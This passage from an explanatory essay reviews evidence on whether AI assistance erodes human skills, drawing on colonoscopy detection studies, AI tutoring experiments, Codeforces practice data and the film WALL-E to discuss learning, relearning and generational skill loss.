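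Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result was a surprise, and attributed it partly to overreliance on AI. But the clinics were also much busier in the second period. Poland had suspended its screening program, so they took more patients off their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The patients were a little younger too, which would lower the detection rate. The researchers adjusted for age and still found a drop, but they couldn't adjust for how long the doctors spent looking, because they had no record of it.

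Norwegian doctors showed no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, performed before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

| Share of patients in whom doctors found a growth | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure to it |
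|---|---|---|---|
| Polish doctors, all experienced (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norwegian doctors, experienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norwegian doctors, inexperienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced Norwegians seem to have kept part of their improvement, but their patients were older in the last phase, and the gain disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for such differences.

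The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the AI is gone. In that case, the Polish doctors' problem was more inattention than forgotten skill. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may hardly have relied on it.

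The Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a real decline either. Its 95 percent confidence interval for the experienced doctors runs from a 24 percent fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12 percent rise. A fall that large would take their detection rate from 28.3 percent to about 23 percent, nearly as big a drop as the one in Poland.

In a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, doctors' detection rates without AI did not fall, and the best detectors kept improving. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls it "a reassuring signal". Pedersen and colleagues are more guarded, because doctors learn a lot in three years anyway, which could hide a loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish study. So far, there is more evidence that AI can stop people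 from learning skills than that it makes experts lose them.

### What protects ability

The hint-giving tutor in Turkey is a real example of Stuart Russell's machine that refuses to tie people's shoelaces. Its instructions barred it from giving the full solution, even if a student asked it to ignore them, and it prevented the harm that the ordinary chatbot did. Students who used it did no better on the exam than those who used books and notes, though they believed it had helped them do better.

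The students also worked on laptops that the researchers had provided, and staff watched to make sure nobody opened another website. At home, a student who wanted the answer could have gone to ChatGPT. Shen and Tamkin saw how strong that temptation is in an early trial of their own experiment, when 35 percent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. About 25 percent still did after a sterner warning, so Shen and Tamkin had to move to another recruitment platform, where they could check recordings of people's screens.

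Requiring students to show that they have learned something may work better than hints alone. FutureEd's *Students Slow Down, Learn More With an AI Tutor* describes an experiment with more than 6,000 middle school students in Tennessee who were practicing fractions. Some had an AI tutor that talked them through their mistakes, and some had to get three questions in a row right before moving on. Students with both the tutor and the requirement learned slightly more math. In Taiwan, according to The Hechinger Report, high school students learning to program in Python did better when software chose problems to suit each of them than when they all worked through the same sequence. Everyone had the same AI tutor, and beginners gained the most. The students had all volunteered for the course, so they were probably more motivated than most.

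Tests without AI give people a reason to practice without it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice and contest site, from 2018 to 2025. The site doesn't enforce limits on AI, so the paper looks for signs of AI use in people's practice records. Stronger signs went with slower improvement among most users, but not among those on the rosters of two major competitions. Among newer users who reached the college competition, those who had shifted furthest toward AI tended to do better without it. The paper's explanation is that qualifying screens out people who let AI do their practice. If so, the competitions may mostly identify the people who learned, but an exam that everyone has to pass could push the others to learn too.

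There is much less evidence that people can regain a skill they have lost to AI. The Norwegian trial comes closest, but it found no clear loss to recover from. Psychologists have known since Hermann Ebbinghaus's memory experiments in the 1880s that people usually relearn something faster than they learned it the first time. That would help the taxi driver, and it would have helped the Axiom's first passengers if they had come home after ten or twenty years. It would not help people born on the ship, because they never learned the skills.

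### What McCrea has to work with

McCrea is therefore a beginner when he takes command, rather than someone recovering an ability. He learns by questioning the ship's computer, much as the more successful students did. The passengers are around the same kind of machine all day but mostly have it do things for them.

A curious person can learn a fair amount from an evening of questions. Contractor and Reyes's students knew little about their topics, yet even those without AI scored 56 percent on a test after about half an hour. A week later, their score had fallen to 50 percent. McCrea uses what he has learned the next day, so he has little time to forget it.

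The film also makes McCrea's task much easier. The ship's records are intact after seven hundred years, the computer can read them to him, and the switch that overrides AUTO still works. He levels the ship by hand, but it navigates home automatically, so he never has to work out where it is. The real pilots had more trouble with that than with flying by hand. If Buy n Large had deleted the records or AUTO had disabled the switch, McCrea could still have failed, even with the same courage and curiosity.

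Farming is much harder to learn than flipping a switch, partly because feedback comes slowly. The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study could run their code and see within seconds whether it worked. A farmer who plants too early may not find out for months and then has to wait until the next year to try again, so forty years of farming provides about forty harvests to learn from.

As long as the robots keep feeding everybody, McCrea can lose his first crop and learn from it, whereas settlers without robots might starve. But the robots could also do the planting, and then he would be like the students with the ordinary chatbot, getting good results with little idea of how. The end credits don't make clear which happened. To find out, someone would have to take the robots away for a season, with enough food stored in case the crop failed.

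### From months to generations

These studies were all far shorter than the Axiom's voyage. Most lasted between an hour and a few months. Okumura and colleagues' study lasted three years. Rismanchian and colleagues used ten years of records, but ChatGPT was available for only a few of those years.

The effects can't simply be multiplied over a longer time. Suppose, for illustration, that AI makes every generation learn 17 percent less, the same as the drop in Turkey. If each generation starts with equally good teachers and books, the loss happens only once. People seven centuries later would still know 83 percent of what their ancestors knew. But if each generation can learn only what the previous one knew, and loses 17 percent of that, the losses compound. After 28 generations of 25 years, people would be left with

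0.83²⁸ ≈ 0.005,

or about half a percent. The same short experiment is compatible with a mild, permanent handicap and with near-total ignorance. Which of these happens depends on whether people who learned less also teach less, and none of these studies tested that.

The experience of software teams suggests how the losses could compound. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) discusses "cognitive debt", a term Kosmyna's team used for reduced mental engagement in individuals and Storey uses for a team's gradual loss of a shared understanding of its own software. A team can lose this understanding without any member getting worse at programming, if the people who understood the system leave and their replacements never needed to learn it. This is close to what Russell fears for civilization. But a team that notices the problem can stop and study its code, and people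 have many years to notice a problem that takes generations to develop.

The machines will also change, so it is risky to extrapolate even a few years ahead. The Turkish students used GPT-4, and the programmers used GPT-4o, a chat model whose code they had to insert themselves. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to have a larger effect on learning because they require even less of the user. Schools and employers can change too, by bringing back supervised exams or choosing tutors that withhold answers.

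*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why it will be hard to tell how people's skills are changing. Controlled experiments can show whether people are learning, but only in small groups. Companies that run AI systems can watch enormous numbers of people use the skills they already have, but can't see whether beginners are developing new ones. According to the paper, current evidence doesn't prove that AI is eroding learning at scale. Repeated tests like those Critch and Krueger proposed would help, provided people took them without AI.

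Researchers could start on the missing step soon, because some students who had ChatGPT in college are now becoming teachers. Researchers could give the same tests to these teachers' pupils and to the pupils of older colleagues.
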